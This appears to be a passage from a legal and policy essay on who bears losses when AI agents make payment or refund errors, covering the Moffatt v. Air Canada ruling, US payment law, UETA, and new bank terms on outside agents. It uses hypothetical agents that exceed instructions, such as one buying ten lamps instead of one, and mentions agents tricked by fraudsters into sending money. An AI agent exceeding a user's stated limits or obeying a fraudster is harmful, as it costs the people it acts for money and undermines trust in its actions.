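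The UK's Financial Conduct Authority expects firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers under its Consumer Duty, and named senior managers remain responsible for harm in their areas. Freshfields reports that a parliamentary committee asked the regulator for practical guidance on what those managers must do about AI. In May 2026 there was still no guidance on who pays when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit.

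In the US, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokers, listed AI agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk in its December 2025 oversight report. It suggested firms consider where to keep a person in the loop. The advice is not binding and leaves brokers free to decide that some actions need no approval.

### When a company's own agent is wrong

If the shop's agent pays a false claim, the shop usually bears the loss. The best-known ruling on losses to the customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow this, and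 Air Canada refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission." It found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one page over another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, or C$812 with interest and fees.

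The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But a company seems to have an even weaker excuse when its agent is the one refusing the refund, since the company gave the agent that power. The case also shows how much effort a small claim takes. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, turned down a C$200 coupon and waited about 15 months after the flight. Most people who lose C$650 to a wrong answer probably won't do any of this.

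The company may want to pass the loss on to whoever supplied the agent, but its contract may not allow that. *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, by Stern and Greenwood, examines the terms between model providers and the businesses that build purchasing agents on their models. Many providers put most of the liability on those businesses, in some cases without a cap, so a small firm that sells agents could owe more than it can pay.

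### When a customer's agent is wrong

It is harder to decide who bears the loss when the customer supplies the agent. Suppose someone tells a shopping agent to buy one lamp for up to $50, and it buys ten for $500. The shop did nothing wrong, and the bank received valid login details or a valid card number.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's analysis from June 2026, explains how US law treats such a payment. The answer depends on how the customer paid:

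| How the customer paid | When the payment counts as authorized | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or transfer from a consumer account | The customer gave the agent the login details, even if it went beyond what they wanted | The customer |
| Consumer credit card | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | The customer, or the shop if the customer can dispute the goods |
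| Wire transfer or business payment order | The bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The account holder |

The credit card rules give the customer more grounds for a dispute, including that the customer did not accept the goods or that they did not arrive as agreed. Someone who simply dislikes the ten lamps has a reason to describe the problem that way. If the dispute succeeds, the card issuer credits the customer and the shop usually bears the loss. Large merchants can shift this risk to the agent's provider by contract, according to Goodwin, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power.

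Goodwin considers disputes between customer and bank largely settled and sees the real risk in disputes between the customer and the company that provides the agent. No statute resolves those, so courts would look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never said that the connection had to be possible. A signed mandate would prove the user's price limit but would not settle whether the agent should have avoided that flight.

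Visa now requires providers of payment agents to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it, and keep records. Following these rules may spare a provider fines from the card network, but the user can still sue. Goodwin also advises pausing for confirmation when the amount or merchant is unusual, but acknowledges that asking users to approve every merchant's terms would make agents less attractive.

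Even for banks, the law on who bears the loss may not be "largely settled." At an industry conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

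### The right to undo an automated error

Another possible protection is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that 49 states have adopted. Stern and Greenwood use the example of an agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They read section 10(2) as allowing the customer to reverse the purchase if the agent provided no way to prevent or correct the error. A contract can't take this right away, even with a disclaimer that makes the customer responsible for every mistake.

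That reading is attractive, but the section's wording fits a slightly different case. It covers an error made by an individual "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". The obvious example is a customer who types 100 instead of 1 on a shop's website and never sees a confirmation page. In the mugs example, the customer typed nothing wrong, and the agent that made the mistake was arguably the customer's own. A court could treat the agent's provider as the other person, since the provider's software took the customer's instruction, or it could decide that the section doesn't apply. Stern and Greenwood themselves describe the law here as largely untested.

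Even if the section applies, the customer has to report the error promptly, return the mugs or follow the seller's reasonable instructions, and not have benefited from the mugs. A customer can meet these conditions for mugs but not for a concert that has already taken place.

UETA also gives companies a reason to ask for approval that has little to do with catching mistakes. Stern and Greenwood point out that if the provider shows the customer the order and the customer approves it, the customer has arguably adopted the purchase. The approval then moves the loss from the provider to the customer, even if the customer gave it as carelessly as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. A court that gives weight to an approval should therefore ask what the screen showed and how many similar requests came before it.

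### What the banks have written into their terms

In the autumn of 2026, US banks tried to avoid these disputes by restricting AI agents' access to accounts. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi does not let outside agents log into accounts or make transactions. Bank of America was limiting access until it could establish who is liable for payments an AI authorizes, and believed a person should approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would also block agents.

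Citi (2026) added a section on outside agents to its online user agreement in November. If a customer gives an agent their login details, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorized, even actions that contradict the customer's instructions. The customer must also monitor the agent, which in effect makes them the human reviewer, but without a review screen or the power to hold a payment. These terms don't apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

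Cardholders have long carried the risk of purchases made by people they lend a card to. Under a Citibank store-card agreement, for example, the customer owes for purchases by anyone they let use the account, even if they never meant to be responsible for those purchases. But someone who lends a card to a cousin knows the cousin and can ask for the money back. They know far less about how an AI agent will behave, and its provider may have disclaimed responsibility.

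Citi goes further by also treating a transfer as authorized when a stranger makes it with login details leaked from the agent. Suppose a thief hacks the agent's provider and takes $3,000 from a customer's checking account. Under federal law, a consumer who promptly reports an unauthorized transfer generally loses no more than $50, and no agreement can waive that protection. The customer gave the password to the agent, not the thief, so they would have a good argument that Citi's clause can't make them pay. Citi's terms make an exception for what applicable law provides, but only in the sentence about the agent's own errors, not in the one about leaks. A customer who reads the agreement could easily conclude that they have no claim.

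Other banks may have similar terms. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, says PNC and Citizens have also revised theirs and gives November 24 as the date for Wells Fargo. The report is second-hand and the exact wording of such clauses matters, so it is weak evidence of what those banks' customers have agreed to. In December, California was examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

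The banks' complaint is reasonable for overspending but weak for leaked passwords. A bank can see that an agent spent $500 but not that the customer asked for one $50 lamp, and customers who bear no loss may choose careless agents. With leaks, the agent's provider can protect the passwords and the bank can question a sudden $3,000 transfer to a new account, but the customer can avoid the risk only by not using agents.

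### Whether liability could replace review

If companies had to pay for all the harm their agents caused, the law might not need to tell them when to use human reviewers. Each company would compare the cost of a control with the losses it prevents, and it knows far more about its own errors than a legislator. To stop double refunds, for example, a shop could limit each claim to one payment instead of having a clerk approve every refund. Because liability would depend on results, a company would also gain little from a reviewer who approves decisions too fast to check them, such as a doctor who signs a denial every 1.2 seconds.

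Even without a new law, a shop has a reason to stop its agent from overpaying, because it loses its own money. It has much less reason to prevent wrongful refusals. If it only has to pay wrongly refused customers the $40 it already owed them, refusing costs it almost nothing, and it keeps the money of those who don't complain.

Assume again that 20% of the agent's proposed refusals are wrong, that a reviewer catches 80% of those, and that a review costs $4. Let *s* be the share of wrongly refused customers who later prove their claim, and *D* the total the shop then pays each of them. A wrongful refusal costs the shop *s* × *D* on average, while paying at once costs $40. Ignoring lost goodwill and legal fees, reviewing refusals saves the shop money only when

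0.2 × 0.8 × (*s* × *D* − $40) > $4

which means that *s* × *D* must be more than $65.

| Customers who prove their claim | Payout needed for each |
|---|---|
| All | More than $65 |
| Half | More than $130 |
| One in ten | More than $650 |

Some US consumer laws allow triple damages, which would be $120 for the $40 refund here. That would be enough only if about 54% of wrongly refused customers proved their claims, and few would try for $40. Letting customers sue as a group would raise that share, but many companies' terms require individual arbitration. Larger fixed penalties would also help, though they would attract false claims and might lead the shop to pay almost everyone.

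In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works best when the company knows more about the risk than the regulator, can afford to pay for the harm, and expects the victims to sue. Companies that sell or use AI agents usually do know more than the regulator, but a startup that sells shopping agents may be unable to pay for the harm. Companies also often have little reason to expect lawsuits from customers who were wrongly refused, because those customers don't know they were wronged.

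Delay is also a problem. Michigan agreed to its settlement seven years after it stopped letting software make fraud findings without human review. Money that arrives that late does little to help people pay their rent, and the officials who chose the software may have left by then.

A company might also ask for human review to count as a legal defense, so that it owes less if an employee approved the decision. That would bring back the incentive to buy the cheapest possible review. The defense is easier to justify if the company has to show what share of planted test cases its reviewers catch, but a court would then have to decide whether, for example, 60% is good enough.

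Some of these weaknesses disappear if customers don't have to sue. The law could require a company that finds a fault in a sample to search its records and pay everyone affected, including those who never complained. In the UK, when a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer, the victim's bank must already reimburse them in most cases, up to £85,000. It splits the cost equally with the bank that received the money. Freshfields suggests that regulators might treat fraud through agents similarly. If a fraudster tricked a customer's agent into sending £10,000, each bank would lose £5,000, so both would have a reason to question the payment before it left. The customer would not need to know whose software failed. But banks might refuse to deal with agents to avoid this cost, and several American banks have already refused without such a rule.
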